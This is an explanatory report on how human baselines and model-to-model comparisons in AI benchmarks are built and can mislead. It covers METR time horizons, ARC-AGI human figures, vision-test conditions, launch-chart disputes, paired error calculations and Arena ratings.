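On ICAR, the models' adjustments cut the error by roughly a third to a half. On TIMSS, only two of the five models had a smaller error than the unadjusted rates, and only slightly. All five ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted rates did, which assume that the whole world performs like the one country they come from. The check is also easier than the real task, because each subgroup is part of the total that the model has to predict.

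Romero and colleagues argue that the weak TIMSS result comes from cultural distance. They sorted the countries into two clusters by how well the method worked. One had a correlation of about 0.59 and included the United States, England and Australia. The other had a correlation of about 0.02 and included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They think the method fails predictably, so future versions could correct for it. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works best, and its estimates are least reliable for the people the original samples left out. Until someone tests more of those people, a level on this scale is best read as a rough estimate.

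### Average, median or best

Two evaluators can test the same people on the same tasks and still report very different human baselines. Suppose an expert succeeds on 60% of tasks. If two such experts try each task independently and the evaluator counts the better attempt, the baseline rises to 84%, since both fail only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. With three experts it is 94%. A model that succeeds on 75% of the tasks therefore beats the average expert but loses to the better of two.

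How much the baseline rises with more experts depends on whether they fail on the same tasks. If every expert can do the same 60% of tasks and none can do the rest, the baseline stays at 60% however many take part. Counting the best attempt also makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt is best, as with repeated tries by a model, and a client with two conflicting legal opinions often can't.

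In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. They tested how well models can design AI experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They recruited 24 researchers for eight tasks, with at least two on each. Each model tried each task six times, and its result is an average over those attempts.

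The top model, Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score as the expert baseline. Its final results were also better, at 1.14 on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. Comparing a model's average with the best human attempt favours the people, so Opus 5.5's lead over the average expert should be at least as large. Opus 4.8, an older model, fell short of the baseline with a multiplier of 0.84, but the experts' results varied widely, so it may still have been better than a typical expert.

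A model can exceed this baseline without exceeding the best researchers in the world. With 24 people on eight tasks, the baseline is the best of about three attempts at each task, and a larger group would probably have set a higher one. The 95% interval covers the choice of tasks and the variation between a model's runs, but not the uncertainty in the baseline, because Jaffe and Sherburn treat the experts' results as fixed.

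The experts were also not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That makes sense for measuring how models compare with human judgement. A laboratory deciding who should run its experiments would instead need to compare models with researchers who use AI as they normally do. It would also care about cost, which averaged $9,123 for an expert's attempt and $282 for one by Opus 5.5.

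### What it means for people to score 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, the test taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. The human figures for the three versions look similar but measure different things.

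| Version | Human figure | What it measures | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | The score of one person who tried all the private tasks | 64% on the public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each task, at least in part, in two tries | 53% or lower on the tasks used to rank models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people completed each game | 42% of plays of the public games |

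The first two averages come from a LessWrong forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which objects to the 100% on the public leaderboard. About nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task. On the tasks the foundation uses to rank models, an average of about 4.8 people succeeded, which gives the 53%. The foundation's own report, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives a success rate of 62% over 13,405 attempts by 407 people, but that figure includes many tasks left out of the final test. A model that scores 60% therefore looks far below human level on the leaderboard, although it does better than the average participant.

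Counting a task as solvable when anyone solves it is a legitimate way to check that the task is not broken and is within human ability. *H-ARC* (2024) describes a study in which about ten people recruited online tried each ARC-AGI-1 task. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person succeeded, which is good evidence on both points. But no one person solved all the tasks, and *H-ARC* acknowledges that the percentage would rise with more participants.

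The rule that two people must succeed lets some very hard tasks through by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen people will. Designers who try many candidate tasks and keep those that pass will keep some of these hard tasks.

For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which it thought happened because they had misunderstood the payments. Leaving out these sessions probably makes the human results look better. The foundation did not select people for special skills, but it also did not balance the group to match any wider population.

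ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completions in 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, all ten players finished, while in another only two of twelve did. The foundation bases official scores on the private games, which are harder, so the completion rate on those is probably lower.

A model's official score depends on a second human baseline, for efficiency. To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, up to a cap. It originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but later switched to the median because one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 40 actions, and a model takes 24. The model scores (12/24)<sup>2</sup>,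 or 25%, against the second-best player and (20/24)<sup>2</sup>, or 69%, against the median. In practice, the foundation found that the change, together with a higher cap, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

Even the median is a harder standard than it sounds, because ARC Prize Foundation calculates it only from people who finished the level. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance". If two players out of twelve finish a level, the baseline is the slower of those two, and the ten who failed don't affect it. To score 100%, a model has to complete every game about as efficiently as the people who finished, while the average participant completed fewer than half of the public games.

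### Using a fixed standard instead

Because there are so many ways to choose a human baseline, an evaluator might prefer to report only a criterion-referenced result, which compares the model with a fixed standard instead of with people. GPT-4's bar exam score was above the pass mark of 270 no matter which month's candidates it is compared with, so the claim that it passed has held up better than the percentile.

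But fixed standards are often designed for people. Examiners chose 270 for human candidates, and could assume they had many abilities that the exam doesn't test. Martínez points out that the multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's work, and that the exam covers general law instead of the law of any one state. A score of 270 may be a reasonable sign that a law graduate is ready to practise but a weaker sign that a model is.

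Fixed scales for different abilities are also hard to compare with each other. In an example from Romero and colleagues, an evaluator could measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone can remember, and grade other abilities against written descriptions. The evaluator couldn't tell from these scales whether remembering eight numbers is a greater achievement than reaching level 3 in another ability. Romero and colleagues therefore keep the written descriptions as the standard and use human results only to set the size of each step. They compare this to horsepower, which James Watt based on horses but engineers can apply to a light bulb.

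Their results suggest the steps need adjusting. They estimate that moving up one level divides the share of people who succeed by about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Without a correction, a model at level 3 in all three would look equally strong in each, even though far fewer people reach that level in attention. These estimates rely on the same extrapolation by language models, so they have the same weaknesses.

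Some decisions need both a standard and a comparison. Suppose that the law firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of its drafts. The assistant, at 8%, and the junior solicitors, at 12%, both exceed that limit. If the firm rejected the assistant for this reason alone, it would leave the work with people who make more mistakes. Adopting the assistant just because it does better than the solicitors would mean accepting a defect rate far above the limit. Only specialists, at 3%, meet the limit, so the firm should send them the drafts where a defect would do real harm. It can give the rest to either the assistant or the solicitors if it is willing to relax the limit for those drafts.

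## Giving people and models comparable conditions

In the contract-drafting test, the solicitors had one hour per draft and the same library of standard clauses as the assistant. At work they would also reuse old contracts, ask colleagues about unusual clauses and spend an afternoon on a difficult request. Taking those things away could lower the human score as much as recruiting weaker solicitors would.

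An evaluator has to match people and the model on tools, time, attempts, instructions, pay, practice and prior knowledge of the material, or state how they differ. Two defensible policies are to give both sides identical conditions and to let each side work under the conditions in which it normally does best. The table applies both policies to the drafting test.

| Condition | Identical conditions | Each side at its normal best |
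|---|---|---|
| Tools | The clause library and nothing else | Assistant: library and an automatic check for missing clauses. Solicitors: library, old contracts and colleagues |
| Time | At most one hour | Assistant: the few minutes it needs. Solicitors: as long as the firm would normally allow |
| Attempts | One draft | Assistant: three drafts, from which the check picks one. Solicitors: one draft, revised after a colleague reads it |
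| Instructions | The same written request | Assistant: a prompt that the vendor has tuned. Solicitors: the request and a call to the client |
| Pay | A flat fee for the solicitors; the assistant has no equivalent | The solicitors' salary, with their reputation at stake |
| Practice | The same three worked examples | Assistant: tuning on old requests. Solicitors: their years in the job |
| Prior knowledge | Requests that neither side has seen | Whatever each side already knows about the client and the law |

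Suppose the assistant beats the solicitors by 92% to 88% under identical conditions but loses by 94% to 96% when each side works at its normal best. Both results can be right. The first is useful to a researcher who wants to know how well the model drafts without help. The firm should give more weight to the second, because it will never make its solicitors work without colleagues. But the second result doesn't show why the solicitors won, because several conditions changed at once.

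Identical conditions are harder to arrange than they sound. A one-hour limit can hurt a solicitor's performance without affecting a program that finishes in minutes. A ban on textbooks disadvantages a person more than a model that learned from thousands of them in training. The model may also have been trained on the test questions, which instructions can't undo. The "normal best" policy is difficult to apply too, because someone has to decide how much tuning is normal for the model.

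In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a person or machine can do from what it does on a given test. A failure may come from a limit unrelated to the ability being tested, such as poor eyesight in a test of reasoning about pictures. Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

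A result is much harder to defend when the evaluator applies one policy to the model and another to the people. A vendor that tunes its assistant for weeks and then tests solicitors without their usual tools will probably exaggerate the assistant's lead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in California, measures the ability of AI agents by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It isn't how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

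Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 automatically marked tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

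METR then timed people on the tasks. Most were contractors with about five years of relevant experience. These contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product). Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had attempted or succeeded at.

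Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for the probability *p* that the model succeeds on a task of human length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is half an hour. In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had the longest 50% horizon, at about 110 minutes.

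A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR mostly gives people and agents the same conditions. Both generally get the same instructions and tools, and both come to the task with little background. There are exceptions. METR barred contractors from using AI tools on the main set of tasks but allowed them on seven long research tasks. For the shortest tasks, it timed its own staff, starting only after they had read the general instructions.

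METR also does not match costs between people and models. Kwa and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of successful model runs cost less than a tenth of what it would cost to have a human expert do the task, assuming the expert is paid about $144 an hour. A model could often have made ten attempts for the cost of one human attempt.

### What each convention does to the number

On several real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues compared the times of contractors who had never seen the code with those of its maintainers. Both groups finished only four of the issues.

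| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score (1 = ready to use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1, on a slightly different version |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The claim that contractors took "5-18x longer" rests on four comparisons. In one, the contractor's work still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The gap is so wide that a larger sample is unlikely to remove it, but the ratio is uncertain.

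The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all of about 30 runs. The models could normally do a five-minute task easily, but not one that takes 93 minutes, the contractor time for this issue. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

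Dividing every horizon by 16 would be a mistake, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background, while the four issues were ordinary work on an existing project. Doing so would turn a two-hour horizon into seven and a half minutes of a maintainer's time. Kwa and colleagues also think the contractors are much more skilled than average software engineers, which shortens the measured task times, whereas a lack of background lengthens them.

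The type of average matters less. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is two and a half, or 25% more. METR reports that using the arithmetic mean would also raise average times in its real data by about 25%. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better.

METR also drops failed human attempts. On the main set of tasks it kept 286 of about 460 attempts, leaving out failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after six. The recorded length is the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. If the third contractor would have needed at least six hours to finish, including that time would raise the mean to at least 3.3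 hours.

Dropping the contractors' failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the models' time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where the contractors often succeeded less than half the time.

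Even the time spent reading instructions can distort the scale. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues estimated that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain an odd result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which estimated how hard each task is for AI directly from the results of 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

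### The contractors' own horizon

The same method can be used to measure people's time horizon. An evaluator includes failed attempts, plots people's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which they succeed half the time. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of around eight hours, but the result was about one and a half. Taken at face value, this means that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the people whose times were used to set the task lengths.

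Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, mainly because of the pay. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, so its payments made it worthwhile for contractors to guess quickly or give up early and switch to a task that would probably earn them more. Other contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task, or gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom.

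METR counts models' failures but not people's. This is less lopsided than it looks, because METR also tries each model on separate practice tasks and adjusts its tools to remove spurious failures before the real test. But it can't be sure which human failures were spurious. If a task needs a lucky guess, for example, people and models will both fail it for the same reason, and only the models' failures will count. Paying contractors by the hour for a serious attempt, whatever the outcome, would make the human horizon much easier to interpret, but it would cost more.

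### Horizons at the edge of the test

A task set is saturated when the best models succeed on nearly all of it, leaving too few hard tasks to measure how much more they can do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

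Those estimates are rough. In a later analysis, METR found that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the tasks listed as longest by the most, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be listed among the longest. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Dropping failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons of the strongest models are too long or too short.

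The fitted curve can also give odd results once models approach the limit of what the test can measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. When METR changed the data to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published also cut the horizon, to just over 7 hours. METR suspects that this happened because the model is good at the few optimisation problems among those tasks, rather than because it had prior knowledge of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

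*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

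Some of the new tasks call for judgement, so a program can't mark them. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. "A week's work" is therefore too broad a description of what the models can do, even within AI research.

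Time horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR found that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes for visual computer use. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should specify the kind of work and the people who set the times.

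The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test, or if METR consistently overestimated how long people take on long tasks.

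### How long people may look at a picture

METR at least publishes its conditions in detail, which developers of tests in which a model answers questions about images rarely do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced such tests and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, 28 did not give the number of participants. One report stated a time limit for the people, and one gave the resolution of their screens. The studies may have been careful, but nobody can reconstruct their conditions from the reports.

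Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten existing tests and reduced each to a choice between two answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but too short to look around it, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question either before or after seeing the image. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 online participants.

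| | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown as long as the person wants | 75.8% | 81.0% |

People's scores in the best and worst conditions differed by 14 points overall and by 24 points on one of the ten tests. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the image, but only 6 beat those who knew the question and could take their time. Whether the other 7 of those 13 were "better than people" depended on the conditions people were tested under, which almost no report gives.

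Few developers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse for a human baseline, but even the most generous condition in the study restricted people. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the published one covers the full test in its original format, but a small screen could account for much of the gap. Questions that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong also came mainly from tests with fine detail. Part of the six models' lead may therefore reflect what people could see rather than how well they reasoned.

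What counts as an identical condition also depends on how a model works. Some of the models in the study process the image and the question separately, like a person who sees the picture before hearing the question. Others process the two together. Kang and colleagues still recommend one standard for all models, which is to show people the question first, let them look as long as they like, and give them the same answer options as the model. Going back to the original two to five options per question lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points. For tests that depend on detail, they recommend either letting people zoom in or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

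### Doctors without colleagues or textbooks

In 2025 Microsoft announced that an AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases four times as accurately as doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes the comparison, which turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model holds the full report and reveals only the information requested. Microsoft's system, in which a language model plays a panel of doctors with different roles, got 80% of diagnoses right when it used o3. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

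The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. Microsoft acknowledged that they might use all of these in normal practice, but defended the restriction as a fair way to compare the system with unaided human performance. Although one can see the conditions as identical, since the AI system could not look anything up either, the restriction hindered it far less because its model had learned from a vast amount of medical writing. The system also had a simulated panel to debate each case, but the panel explains little of the gap, because o3 got 78.6% without it.

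Critics could also object that the doctors were generalists. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, which the exercise did not allow.

A Google study gives some idea of how much the missing resources matter. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues gave clinicians 302 cases from the same journal and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Without help, the clinicians included the right diagnosis among their first ten about a third of the time. With search engines and other standard resources, they did so 44.4% of the time, while Google's model alone did so 59.1% of the time. References would therefore probably have narrowed the gap in Microsoft's study without closing it. But the two studies set different tasks, and neither shows how doctors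 would have done with a specialist to consult.

Microsoft's result supports the claim that its system diagnoses rare, published cases far more accurately than generalists working alone from memory. A hospital that wants to know whether the system would improve its diagnoses should compare it with doctors who can look things up, consult colleagues and refer patients.

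## Comparing one model with another

Two models are easier to test under identical conditions than a model and a doctor, because both models can get the same questions, tools and computing budget. But developers usually run the tests on their own models and copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so two scores side by side on a launch chart may come from quite different tests.

### Settings that change a score

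A model's score depends a lot on its scaffolding, which testers also call its harness. It also depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. The table shows how much one model's score can change when a tester changes a single setting. Its figures come from *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, Scientific American) and from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently.

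| Setting | Model and test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 63% with the standard harness, 99.9% with a more powerful one | Forlini |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done by typing commands | 59% in a general index, 56% inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex | Artificial Analysis |
| Tools | Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with them | Scientific American |
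| Number of agents | Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam | 38.6% with tools, 44.4% for a version with several agents | Scientific American |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test | 5.5%, or 11.5% at a level that customers cannot buy | Forlini |
| Grading model | Muse Spark 1.2 on a combined index | 2.7 points higher after a change of grader, which moved most models by less than one point | Artificial Analysis |

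Prompts differ too, as some testers include worked examples while Artificial Analysis gives only instructions. The test version also matters. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has harder tasks than version 2.1, and a chart labelled just "Terminal-Bench" could refer to either.

A shared name can make different measures look comparable. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, while Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% on its own test. Both figures may be correct, since the tests are different, but outsiders can't work out why they are so far apart. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in its test.

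### Two disputed launch charts

In February 2025 xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which xAI said was only a week old. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels this score "cons@64". The model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains.

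Such a vote can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many different mistakes. The right answer will almost always win the vote, so the model's score on that question rises from 40% to nearly 100%. If the model is instead right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that wrong answer will almost always win.

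An OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart left out the 64-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On first attempts, both Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high, according to Tech Edition (2025). Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used," quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. OpenAI's earlier charts had mainly compared its own models with each other, according to Tech Edition.

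Voting is a legitimate way to use a model, because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But it takes 64 answers per question, and a chart that includes voting scores for one model should include them for all. The dispute did not invalidate xAI's 93.3% as a score for 64 attempts, but the chart did not support the claim that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini-high.

OpenAI faced questions about its chart in September 2026, when it changed the launch page for GPT-6 Astra several times in just over a day. Forlini compared archived copies of the page.

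| Score | First version, 3 September | Later that afternoon | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20 and then settled at about 15 as Fable's reported score changed. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. On a health test, for example, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. But the ten-point change on FrontierMath was larger than the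 variation OpenAI described, and readers could not tell which setting had changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what they had altered.

The page also had a disclaimer that scores "are the maximum at any effort". That is a reasonable way to show each model's best performance, provided every model on the chart gets the same treatment. A customer who uses a cheaper setting should expect worse performance.

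### How big a lead has to be

Even with identical settings, one model can beat another by luck. Suppose models A and B take the same test of 500 questions. A answers 400 correctly (80%) and B answers 385 (77%), so A leads by 3 points. If each had answered its own random sample of questions, the standard error of that lead, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) = 0.026

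or 2.6 points. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, so it would run from −2.1 to 8.1 points.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to include many easy ones, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired calculation therefore looks at the difference on each question, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose only A answers 40 of the questions and only B answers 25. The standard error of the lead is then

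√(((40 + 25) / 500 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. The paired interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points and just includes zero, so A is probably better, but the test falls slightly short of the usual standard of evidence. If the same proportions held on 1,000 questions, the interval would be 0.8 to 5.2 points.

The paired error can't be worked out from the two totals. In every row of the next table, A gets 400 questions right and B gets 385.

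| Only A right | Only B right | Paired standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 points | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 40 | 25 | 1.6 points | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 100 | 85 | 2.7 points | −2.3 to 8.3 |

The lead is more certain the more often the models succeed and fail on the same questions. A reader needs each model's result on each question to know which row applies.

Without results for each task, some large leads on real leaderboards are hard to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 52.0%, from three runs of 66 tasks. The unpaired standard error of this 7-point lead is about 5 points if a repeated run is as informative as a new task, and nearly 9 if a model always gets the same result on the same task. Either way, the lead is less than two standard errors. A paired calculation might well show that Astra is ahead,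 but it would need the results for each task.

### Publishing the result for each question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that testers should publish results for each question by default. Testers already have the questions, the model's settings, its answers and the mark for each answer after every test run, but they routinely discard these details once they have the average score.

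OpenEval is a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, built to show that publishing such data is practical. It stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, and records the model's settings, so that readers can check whether two models were tested in the same way.

The paper mainly argues that average scores alone can't show whether a test measures what it should. For example, if weak models get a question right more often than strong ones do, the answer key may be wrong, but an average wouldn't show this. Recent models also score higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on the original MMLU, although MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder. The averages don't show whether the models improved, the test became too easy to separate them, or its questions leaked into their training data.

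That last possibility is also a reason not to publish the questions, because developers could train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats this problem, and the work of agreeing on a common format, as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores. A tester who wants to keep a test private could still publish a code number for each question and whether each model got it right. This would be enough for a paired comparison, though outsiders couldn't check for faulty questions.

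### Ratings built from votes

Many good answers can't be marked against a key, so some leaderboards ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating R and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes under the formula

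P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

The number 400 sets the scale, which comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. Models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating doesn't change its result. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. Artificial Analysis uses such ratings in several tests with AI judges. It sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 on one test and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1,600 on another, so a rating of 1,300 is above the reference model on the first test and below it on the second.

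Ratings also depend on who votes. Suppose programmers prefer model X to model Y 70% of the time, and novelists prefer Y 70% of the time. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, X wins 54% of them and leads by 28 rating points. If programmers cast only 30%, X wins 42% and trails by 56 rating points. The same would happen if the voters stayed the same but the mix of coding and writing prompts changed.

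A model's rating can change because of a third model. The formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X should beat Z. Suppose instead that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating. If Z is then removed, X leads Y by 70 points, although people's preferences between X and Y haven't changed.

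### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4 in 2025.

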